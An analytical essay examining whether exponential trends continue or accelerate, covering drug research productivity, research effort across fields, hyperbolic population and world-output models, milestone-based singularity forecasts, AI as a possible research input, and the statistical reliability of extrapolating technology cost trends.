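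The second reason concerns the tests researchers use to choose among candidate drugs. When an animal or laboratory test predicts patients' responses well, researchers find good drugs, those drugs become generics, and the test loses its commercial use. The illnesses that still lack good drugs, such as advanced Alzheimer's, are the ones with poor tests. Screening a hundred times as many compounds helps little if the test can't pick out the ones that work. This account seems plausible because it explains why the decline was gradual and why cheaper tools did so little to stop it.

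The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals roughly doubled, and the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), a yearly review by the American drug regulator, gives an average of about 47 a year from 2016 to 2025. But spending then rose too. FRED's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), a table on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's statistics site, shows pharmaceutical research spending in the United States rising from $75 billion in 2016 to $123 billion in 2024, in 2017 dollars. Dividing approvals by spending gives 0.54 drugs per billion dollars for 2016–2018, 0.49 for 2019–2021 and 0.39 for 2022–2024. The last drop, of more than a fifth in three years, is about as steep as the decline in the original Eroom's law.

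Three years of drug approvals are a small sample, and a drug approved in 2023 reflects research that began perhaps a decade earlier. If we compare each group of approvals with spending ten years earlier, the ratio falls only from 0.81 in 2019–2021 to 0.73 in 2022–2024, because spending was nearly flat after 2007. If the lag is that long, the large budgets of recent years have not yet had time to produce drugs, but they may still do so.

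Since 2010 the ratio of drug approvals to spending has risen and then fallen back. Twenty to thirty approvals against the $65 billion spent in 2010 is 0.31 to 0.46 per billion, and the figure for 2022–2024 is within that range. If the ratio had kept halving every nine years, it would have fallen by nearly two-thirds by 2023. So Eroom's law no longer describes the trend, but drug research has not become steadily more productive either.

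Other measures give a similar impression. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review covering the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, finds that efficiency has stabilised but that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive". The consultancy Deloitte, which has tracked the largest companies since 2010, reports in *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* that the average cost of bringing a drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The expected return on research fell from 10.1% to 1.2% in 2022 and recovered to 7.0% in 2025, but without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

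All of these ratios depend on the spending estimate and the drug count used. Johnson & Johnson (2025) cites an estimate of $276 billion for global drug research in 2021, while the usual figure, from an American trade association, is $102 billion. Using the larger figure would make the ratio much lower, though its trend might not change. Counting drugs is also crude, because it gives a drug of marginal benefit the same weight as one that transforms the treatment of a common disease. Half of the 46 drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, and Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen.

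### The effort behind a steady trend

Drug research is an extreme case of a more general pattern. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb ask how much research it takes to keep a technology or an economy growing at a given rate. They treat the growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. If twice as many researchers produce the same 2% growth, their productivity has halved.

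The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Dividing by wages, rather than by the price index most studies would use, keeps a pay rise for scientists from counting as extra research. But as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. The pay of a researcher of fixed ability may then have risen faster than the average wage, in which case research effort would have grown less than it appears. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues repeat the calculations in their appendix with wages growing one percentage point a year faster. The table gives a selection of these more cautious results, along with $\beta$, which measures how quickly research gets harder.

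| Case | Period | Research productivity, change per year | $\beta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | none |
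| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 |

In the main estimates the declines are about a point steeper. For the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold. The drug figures need separate handling because they measure output as the number of approvals in a year, not as percentage growth. In the main estimates, drug research effort rose ninefold from 1970. Productivity was down by a factor of 11 in 2007 but by a factor of 5 in 2014, so this series shows the same recovery after 2010 as the others. For particular diseases, the economists count the years of life saved by falling death rates. Research productivity fell for breast cancer and heart disease, but hardly at all for cancer as a whole when they measured effort by scientific publications.

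If researchers spread out over a growing range of products, research productivity for the whole economy would appear to fall even if each product were no harder to improve than before. A decline within a single product, such as corn or computer chips, is much harder to explain that way, which is a reason to examine single products as well as the whole economy.

Moore's law is the most important case for arguments about exponentials. The number of researchers needed for each doubling of the transistor count also grew exponentially, by nearly 7% a year, and ended up more than 18 times as large as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts alone don't show this growing effort, so they make the trend appear to continue by itself.

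The relation between growth and effort can be written as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha A^{-\beta} S$$

where $A$ is the level of the technology, $S$ the effective number of researchers and $\alpha$ a constant. Research productivity is $\alpha A^{-\beta}$. With $\beta$ above zero it falls as the technology advances, and to hold growth at a steady rate $g$ the number of researchers has to grow at the rate $\beta g$. If the number stops growing when the growth rate is $g_0$, the formula gives

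$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1+\beta g_0 t}$$

Growth continues, but its rate halves after $1/(\beta g_0)$ years. That is about 14 years for chips, with $\beta$ at 0.2 and a continuous growth rate of 35% a year, and about 24 years for the American economy, on the cautious estimates.

Few fields have been easier than chips per doubling, as measured by $\beta$. Each doubling of transistor density made further research only 13% less productive, while a doubling of total factor productivity would make it about 82% less productive. Research productivity still fell faster for chips than for the economy, and chips needed so many more researchers, because the industry went through so many doublings.

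Growth can continue despite a falling ratio if a richer and larger economy pays for more researchers, as it has so far. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has risen 3.4-fold since 1981. With China and Russia included, the number rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3% a year. The number of human researchers can't keep growing that fast indefinitely, because world population now grows by less than 1% a year, but AI may become a new source of research effort.

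Economists have disputed the paper's benchmark more than its data. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version, questions why the benchmark should be constant percentage growth. If researchers who add the same amount each year are doing equally well, a falling percentage doesn't show that research is getting harder. Counting absolute gains reverses the result for chips, because the number of transistors that a year of research adds to a chip has risen far more than the 18-fold increase in research effort. It changes much less elsewhere. Corn yields gain about as many bushels a year as they did in the 1960s, from a much larger research effort. The drug figures already use absolute numbers, and they still fall. By a rough calculation, the whole economy's yearly gain has about doubled in absolute terms, while research effort has grown 23-fold.

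Later work mostly agrees with the main finding. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews this finding alongside evidence from other papers and concludes that the effort needed for each improvement keeps rising across varied fields. The cotton result above suggests that the "mostly" in his title is fair.

### The Great Acceleration

*The Trajectory of the Anthropocene* (Steffen and colleagues, 2015) makes the best case for broad exponential change. It charts 24 indicators from 1750 to 2010. Twelve describe human activity, among them population, output, energy use, fertiliser, large dams, telephones and international tourism. The other twelve describe the planet, including carbon dioxide, surface temperature, fish catches and the loss of tropical forest. Nearly all climb steeply after about 1950, a pattern the paper calls the Great Acceleration.

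The evidence is impressively broad, and the indicators weren't chosen to make a point about computers. Some have also grown quickly for decades. International tourist arrivals rose from about 25 million in 1950 to about 1.4 billion in 2024, or more than 5% a year. But the charts use linear scales, on which any exponential growth looks like a sudden take-off. If a quantity grew at a steady 2% a year from 1750 to 2010, 70% of its total rise would come after 1950. The steep curves therefore don't prove that growth sped up in the middle of the 20th century, although growth in population and output did.

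Several of these trends have since slowed, stopped or reversed. Marine fisheries have landed around 80 million tonnes a year, with no upward trend, since the late 1980s. The ozone layer stopped thinning after governments banned the chemicals responsible. Dam building slowed decades ago, and fertiliser use and paper production have hardly grown since the mid-2010s. Foreign direct investment was lower in 2024 than in 2007. There are already more mobile phone subscriptions than people, so the number of telephones has little room left to grow. Population is still rising, but its growth rate has fallen from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to less than 1%. But carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is still rising, and faster than in 2010.

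Most of the Great Acceleration indicators are also poor measures of achievement. Energy, water, fertiliser and dams are inputs, while carbon dioxide and forest loss are side effects. A flatter energy curve would not be a failure if a country had found a way to live equally well on half the energy. Total output is the main exception because it is close to a result that people want, and it grows more slowly than several of the inputs.

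Science and medicine show the same division. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and colleagues, 2021) puts the long-run growth of the scientific literature at 4.1% a year, a doubling every 17 years. Papers are a product of research, but they are a means to better health or higher incomes. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025) records that American pharmaceutical research spending rose from $159 million in 1959 to $150 billion in 2024, or 11% a year. After allowing for a roughly eightfold rise in general prices, spending still grew more than a hundredfold. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development worldwide quadrupled between 2001 and 2025, then fell by 3.9% in 2026, partly because of a change in data collection. Yearly drug approvals are about twice what they were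 before 2010.

Inputs such as spending, papers and energy are easier to count than outcomes such as lifespans and harvests, and people can increase inputs simply by deciding to spend more. A collection of exponential curves will therefore tend to contain many inputs and few outcomes. These curves can support a forecast about inputs, but they are weak evidence that life is changing exponentially, because effort can rise exponentially while outcomes improve linearly or not at all.

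### What official statistics miss

Defenders of the exponential view reply that official figures leave out many improvements. Statisticians find it hard to value a better camera or a new kind of medicine, and free services such as search engines barely enter measured output. If inflation figures don't account for improvements in quality, they are too high, and measured growth is too low.

The objection has merit, and economists have tried to estimate how much growth official figures miss. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a panel the US Senate appointed, concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, and attributed a little over half of that to new goods and better quality. In *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, Aghion and colleagues (2019) studied products that disappear when better ones replace them, and estimated that official figures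 missed around half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013. Adding half a point to the recent 1.3% growth in American output per person would cut the doubling time from 53 years to about 39, which is a meaningful correction but still slow exponential growth.

Free online services might justify a larger correction to measured growth. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans what they would have to be paid to do without various online services, and the median answer for search engines was about $17,500 a year. That gain would roughly double measured growth if it were spread over the two decades or so in which people adopted search engines. However, output figures have never included such benefits. People would also demand large sums to give up piped water or antibiotics, so a fair comparison would have to raise growth in earlier periods too. Similarly, Byrne,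 Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) argue that statisticians were already missing a good deal before American productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, and that the errors do not seem to have grown enough to explain the slowdown.

Mismeasured quality doesn't affect figures for bushels per acre, years of life or aircraft speed, because they don't use a price index. It could matter for new drugs, because a count of approvals ignores how much good each drug does. It can't account for the fall in research productivity across the whole economy. Research effort is 23 times what it was in the 1930s, so research productivity would have held steady only if the growth rate had also risen 23-fold, from around 2% a year to more than 40%.

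## Whether change as a whole is speeding up

Growth in most of these fields has been steady or slowing for decades, but a few decades are a small part of economic history. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia (David Roodman, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020). Some writers conclude that the growth rate tends to rise, and several have extrapolated that rise until the rate becomes infinite, usually at a date between 2020 and 2050.

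### Why growth might feed on itself

The standard explanation needs only two assumptions. Let $N$ be the number of people and $A$ the level of technology. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can copy it, then technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cN$$

The other assumption is that food limits the population, so that better technology keeps proportionally more people alive. $N$ then grows at the same percentage rate as $A$, which gives

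$$\frac{dN}{dt} = cN^2, \qquad N(t) = \frac{1}{c\,(T-t)}$$

This is the hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at the date $T$. A more general version is $dN/dt = sN^{1+B}$, where $B$ measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the level. Growth is exponential when $B=0$, and $N$ reaches infinity at a finite date for any $B$ above zero.

### The population formula of 1960

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. They argued that people who can communicate also cooperate, so larger numbers might help a population grow. Their result was

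$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

The formula reaches infinity in November 2026. The paper gives the date as Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, with a margin of five and a half years either way. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the choice of day a joke.

The formula's values are easy to compare with United Nations estimates of the actual population:

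| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth rate in formula | Actual growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

For three decades the forecast looked too low, if anything. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the population was then about 8% above the curve. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

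But the growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1%. The population was so far above the curve that, even with slower growth, the curve took about 25 years to catch up. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the problem by 1980, when the formula required 2.1% a year and rising, while the population was growing at about 1.8% and slowing. Someone who checks only the level of a trend can therefore miss for a long time that it has broken.

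The link from technology to population growth failed. Better farming and medicine had always meant more surviving children, but as countries grew richer, parents chose to have fewer children. Cohen said von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Biology would have stopped the trend soon afterwards anyway, because growth of 14% a year would require nearly every woman of childbearing age to have a baby about every 20 months.

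*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) objects that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected social or ecological limits to intervene. That seems right. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that a constant population would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). The population is still growing, because death rates fell too and many countries have young populations. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put it at around 8.3 billion a month before that date.

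Even the good fit to the past applies to a shorter period than von Foerster thought. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted new curves to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years, and then its growth accelerated gently. The steep hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, and it reaches infinity in 2030. That date is hard to determine. Yakovenko describes earlier work by Johansen and Sornette, who tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found that all three gave something close to a simple hyperbola.

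### A million years of estimates

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) made a more careful test, using population estimates that go back a million years. He found that the growth rate between one estimate and the next was higher when the population was larger. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that Kremer's estimate of $B$ was 1.22 for data up to 1960, which means that when the population was twice as large, its growth rate was about 2.3 times as high.

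Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the most advanced technology was in Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The comparison tests the mechanism without relying on the shape of one curve, but it covers only a few regions, and they differed in crops and animals as well as population.

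Kremer's basic model assumes that income stays at subsistence level, which was roughly true until about 1800. A reader's reply to *Modeling the human trajectory* notes that the model then stops working, because people no longer turn economic progress into more children, and that Kremer adjusted it for this reason. The reply adds that models of early growth naturally break down. Kremer's work is good evidence that larger populations used to innovate faster, but it doesn't show when any future growth explosion would happen.

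The economist Robin Hanson saw steps in the same history where others saw a smooth curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, a paper he later revised, describes two million years of world product as a sum of exponentials:

$$Y(t) = \sum_i c_i\,e^{r_i t}$$

Each term has a constant growth rate $r_i$. A fast-growing term can start too small to notice and eventually overtake the rest. Hanson calls the main terms hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before.

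If another such step sped up growth a hundredfold, an economy that doubles every 15 years would double about every eight weeks. Hanson's estimates have varied a lot, though. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) suggested a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years, while versions of the full paper say days or weeks. Such variation is unsurprising because the record contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson wrote that the data "weakly" suggest the result. His longer conclusion, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, depends on the next transition resembling the earlier ones.

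Growth in steps also gives much less warning than hyperbolic growth, which should already be speeding up as the date approaches. Under Hanson's model, growth could stay at 3% until the new mode takes over, so steady growth today is weak evidence against it and his forecast is very hard to test.

### Roodman's model of world product

In the most thorough attempt, Roodman estimated gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people times a subsistence income of $400) and ends at $73.6 trillion. He fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to the series, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift the whole later path.

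To see how much the shocks matter, Roodman simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. One economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE. Simulations that started from the actual economy of 2019 varied much less. Their median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that output never explodes was about one in $10^{69}$. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model also implies an even chance that world product will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

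The 16-year range accounts for random shocks and imprecise estimates of the model's parameters, but not for the chance that the model has the wrong form. Roodman found signs that it does. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and the last four data points, all since 1990, were lower than predicted.

Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55. A smooth curve with that value, reaching infinity in 2047, grows at $1/[B(2047-t)]$, or about 6.5% in 2019. The world economy had actually doubled over the previous 19 years, which is 3.7% a year. In 2026 the curve grows at almost 9%, while world growth has recently been around 3%. The size of the economy in 2019 was still close to the curve, although its growth rate had already fallen well below the curve's, as happened with population in the 1980s.

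Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output either. He treats the result as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run, and he points out that an unstable economy can collapse as well as boom. When he added natural resources to a version of the model, the boom used them up and output collapsed. New technology also takes time to spread, which would keep growth finite even if it became very fast.

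His theoretical argument is harder to dismiss. The usual textbook model of growth takes as given that technology improves at a fixed rate, and steady growth follows from that assumption. In Roodman's model, output is invested in technology as well as in machines and education. Suppose that an economy starts with one unit of each input and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation it doubles its labour, capital and skills, which doubles output, and it also doubles its technology, which doubles output again, to four units. The larger output buys four times as much investment, so in the next generation each input rises from two units to six. Output then grows ninefold, to 36, after growing fourfold in the previous generation.

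The falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues documented doesn't automatically prevent acceleration. In Roodman's illustrative model, an exponent measures how the existing level of technology affects further research. Acceleration remains possible unless this exponent is below about −9, and American data imply roughly −3. But the result requires every input, including labour, to grow with output. That assumption fit the world reasonably well before 1800, when richer societies had more surviving children, but it fits poorly now. If labour doesn't depend on output, the same model can settle into steady growth.

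Growth in American income per person looks steady. It has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820, though it has slowed in the past two decades. Roodman replies that no simple theory explains this steadiness, and that the last two centuries could be a pause in a longer acceleration. He may be right, but if acceleration can pause for two centuries, there is little reason to trust a date of 2047.

### Dates from lists of milestones

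Another group of forecasts uses lists of historical turning points. In 2005 Kurzweil published a chart based on 15 lists of key events, from the origin of life to the computer. He plotted how long ago each event occurred against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales. The points fell near a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present. He used many lists because critics had said he chose the events to suit his argument.

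Others give the pattern a number. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, found that each technological revolution arrived after an interval 2.67 times shorter than the last, and put the end of the series at 2004, give or take 15 years. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had each interval half as long as the one before, with the end in 2040. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, collects these forecasts as "independent projections" and argues that they converge around 2030:

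| Forecast | Basis | Original date | Turchin's update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| von Foerster and colleagues (1960) | world population | 2026 | none |
| Vinge (1993) | judgement about AI | 2005–2030 | 2030 |
| Panov | technological revolutions | 2004 | 2024 |
| Schmidhuber (2006) | historical milestones | 2040 | 2036 |

The convergence is weaker than it sounds. The 2030 date is an average of the three updated dates, which span 12 years. One of them comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Turchin's table uses the upper end of that range. Panov's updated date has already passed, and so has von Foerster's.

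Panov's date also depends heavily on the latest events in the list. His last two reference points are 1830 and 1950. The gap between them is 120 years, so the next revolutions should come after 45 years, then 17, then 6, and the series ends at about 2021. Turchin replaces those points with the end of the Cold War in 1991 and the start of the neural network boom in 2012. The remaining intervals are then about eight years, three years and so on:

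$$2012 + \frac{21}{2.67-1} \approx 2024.6$$

This version predicted revolutions in 2020 and 2023. Writing in 2021, Turchin mentioned the Covid pandemic but saw no other significant sign of acceleration. A supporter might now say that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was the revolution predicted for 2023. But there is no advance definition of a revolution, so almost any eventful decade can be made to fit the prediction.

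A more basic problem is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose a historian picks one landmark from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the series converges on the year the historian is writing. A historian who did the same in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. Schmidhuber himself suggested that his pattern might reflect how people allocate memory to the past. If everyone who draws up a list has the same bias, neither a longer list nor an average of 15 lists solves the problem.

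The forecasts share sources too. Modis, the forecaster who thinks Kurzweil mistakes S-curves for exponentials, had gathered most of the lists that Kurzweil used, and Turchin says that Schmidhuber's data points are similar to Panov's. The population and output series also overlap. Hanson relied mainly on a world product series that the economist Brad De Long had built from older population estimates. Roodman compiled his own series, but most people lived near subsistence until 1800, so for most of history his output figures are essentially population figures multiplied by a constant. The historians McEvedy and Jones, whose population estimates are among the most widely used, joked that they had occasionally "just pulled numbers out of the sky".

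Few of these researchers have tested how well their curves fit. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* says that Kremer's is the only earlier paper he has found with an explicit statistical model. The evidence consists of rough population estimates and lists of memorable events, and only the population estimates are measurements.

### The same data as a slowdown

Modis fitted a logistic curve to much the same milestones as Kurzweil and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that the rate of change is near its all-time peak, so future milestones will come further apart. The Russian historian Andrey Korotayev took a similar view in 2018. By Turchin's account, he found that the various series converge around 2027–2029 and concluded that the old trend would end then and a global slowdown would begin.

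Past data can hardly separate the two readings, for much the same reason that an early logistic curve passes for an exponential. Yakovenko's population formula shows how close an exploding curve and a levelling one can be:

$$N(t) = \frac{C}{\sqrt{(T-t)^2+\tau^2}}$$

The curve is close to a hyperbola when $T$ is far away, but it peaks at $T$ and then declines. With his value of 32 years for $\tau$, it is only 5% below the true hyperbola a century before the peak. Historical population estimates are often less accurate than that. The gap grows to over 30% by thirty years before the peak, which is why the slowdown became obvious only after 2000.

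Levelling-off curves can give bad dates as well. Yakovenko expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but by DeGeurin's figure it was already above that in October 2026. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower. The United Nations expects a peak in the 2080s. Korotayev's general reading is still better supported for population, which has been growing more and more slowly for over half a century. The case is less clear for output, because world growth has been slower than a hyperbola requires but has not fallen steadily.

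### Researchers without people

People who expect an AI-driven acceleration can accept nearly all of this. They argue that growth stopped accelerating because extra output stopped producing extra people, and that AI could restore that link. If a company can turn money into computing power, and computing power into research, then more output again means more researchers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion in growth. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that growth unsurprisingly hasn't risen since 1880, because ideas get harder to find, but that it could accelerate again if output could once more increase the population.

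In the relation between growth and research effort used earlier, the growth rate of technology is $\alpha A^{-\beta}S$, where $S$ is the effective number of researchers. If $S$ rises in proportion to $A^{\gamma}$, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\gamma-\beta}$, so growth accelerates only when $\gamma$ exceeds $\beta$. For the American economy, the cautious estimate of $\beta$ is 2.5, so growth would accelerate only if the effective number of researchers rose more than 5.7-fold with each doubling of productivity. For computer chips, $\beta$ is 0.2, and a 15% rise with each doubling would be enough.

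AI might achieve even the factor of 5.7 needed for the whole economy. By a standard calculation, doubling productivity raises output nearly threefold once investment catches up, and the research budget grows by the same factor if research keeps its share of spending. The cost of an AI researcher would then have to halve in the time productivity takes to double, which is more than 70 years at recent rates. Computing costs have fallen far faster than that.

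The main difficulty is that AI may not be able to do all of the research. Any steps that still need people, patients or slow physical experiments would limit the pace, however cheap the rest becomes. Something similar happened in drug research, where screening compounds became vastly cheaper but approvals per dollar kept falling.

History supports the claim that growth tends to accelerate when output produces more researchers. It can't show that AI will turn output into more researchers, because until very recently every researcher was a person. It also can't show when an AI-driven acceleration would happen. The years 2026 and 2047 come from how fast people had children and spread ideas over thousands of years, and a feedback loop running through data centres would have its own speed and starting point. Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are much better evidence about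 that speed and starting point.

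## How long exponentials last and how well they forecast

An argument for short deadlines depends only on AI's trend continuing at roughly its recent rate for a few more years, not on growth speeding up. Researchers can check how often technology cost trends continue like this by backtesting, which means making forecasts from past dates, as Nagy and colleagues did to compare Wright's law with Moore's.

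### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond treat the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount $\mu$, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$. Each shock has a permanent effect. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, their expected cost in every later year is also 10% higher than it would have been. The more common approach is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat any departure from it as temporary, so that cost returns to the line after a bad year.

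To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last $m$ yearly changes and assumes that the average will continue. If the size of the shocks is known, the variance of the error is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of $m$ noisy changes is typically off by $K/\sqrt{m}$, and the forecast repeats that error every year. In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate $K$ from the same changes. This makes the expected squared error, relative to the estimated $K^2$, larger by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is 2 for five yearly changes and close to 1 for thirty.

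The two terms are equal when $\tau = m$, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the length of the record, most of its variance comes from error in estimating the drift. With ten years of data, a five-year forecast has 5 units of variance from shocks and 2.5 from the drift, while a twenty-year forecast has 20 from shocks and 40 from the drift. If yearly shocks are about 10%, the typical error is a factor of 1.3 at five years and 2.2 at twenty.

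Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly. They based each forecast on only the latest five yearly changes, so they could make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because the shocks are correlated, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. Adding one parameter for this correlation, with the same value for every technology, brings the predicted errors into line with the real ones. They chose that value to produce the match, which makes the agreement less impressive, although a single value had to work for all 20 horizons.

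Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years, the longest that could be tested on a reasonable number of technologies. If improvement rates had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse. The data include several clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the method. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although few of the series are long enough to test this.

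Leaving out the technologies that failed to improve makes the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they would have been, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out. Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts based on time and forecasts based on cumulative production usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so checking one against the other does not help much.

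### A trend seven years old

The record of how long a task AI can complete begins with models from 2019, so it covers about seven years. To see what seven years of data can support, take a hypothetical technology whose cost has halved every year for that long. Let the estimated $K$ be 0.4, close to the 0.38 that Farmer and Lafond found for memory chips. (Fast-improving technologies in their data tend to have larger shocks.) The formula then gives these ranges, without the correction for correlated shocks:

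| Years ahead | Variance due to the estimated trend | Expected halvings | 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13% | 1 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 1.3 to 4.7 |
| 7 | 50% | 7 | 3.9 to 10.1 |
| 14 | 67% | 14 | 8.6 to 19.4 |

Seven years ahead, the central forecast is a 128-fold fall in cost, but the range runs from about 15-fold to 1,100-fold. Correlated shocks would widen the range by roughly a third. A thirty-year record would narrow the range 14 years ahead from 5.4 halvings either side of the central forecast to 3.4.

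Forecasts over short horizons are much less uncertain. Three years ahead, most of the uncertainty comes from new shocks, and the technology almost certainly keeps improving. This supports the case for short deadlines, which needs only a short extrapolation. The same seven-year trend is much weaker evidence for a prediction that advanced AI will arrive in 2045. Progress could also be faster or slower than forecast, so the uncertainty is no reason to expect slower progress.

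Companies release new AI models every few weeks, but in the random-walk model the extra data points hardly make AI's trend better established than its age suggests. The trend is estimated by the average yearly change, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so everything in between cancels out. More frequent data do improve the estimate of $K$.

They would help if the scatter were mostly measurement error, as when a benchmark happens to suit one company's model, because such errors don't accumulate. But a delayed chip factory or a new training method affects everything that follows. AI data probably contain both kinds of noise. If measurement error dominates, the table's ranges are too wide for AI.

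### Extrapolation against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert forecasts with trend-based forecasts for six energy technologies. The expert forecasts came from surveys in which experts gave probabilities for future costs. The trend-based forecasts were made from past dates with four models based on either time or production. When both were checked against actual costs in 2019, the models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

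The models' central forecasts were also closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers. But both the models and the experts overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six. The researchers suspect that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the five errors largely share one cause, and they don't show that extrapolation is generally too cautious. The researchers warn against applying the result to all technologies, since the comparison covers few of them and at most ten years.

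Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Experts seem to do better when they judge a technology's design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex and customised a technology's components were, then looked up how fast similar technologies had become cheaper. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

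That approach is useful for young technologies, which have too little history to fit a curve. But even a correct learning rate may not be enough for an accurate forecast. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, shows that forecasts with the same learning rate can differ substantially, depending on whether experience with one design or in one region also lowers costs for other designs or regions.

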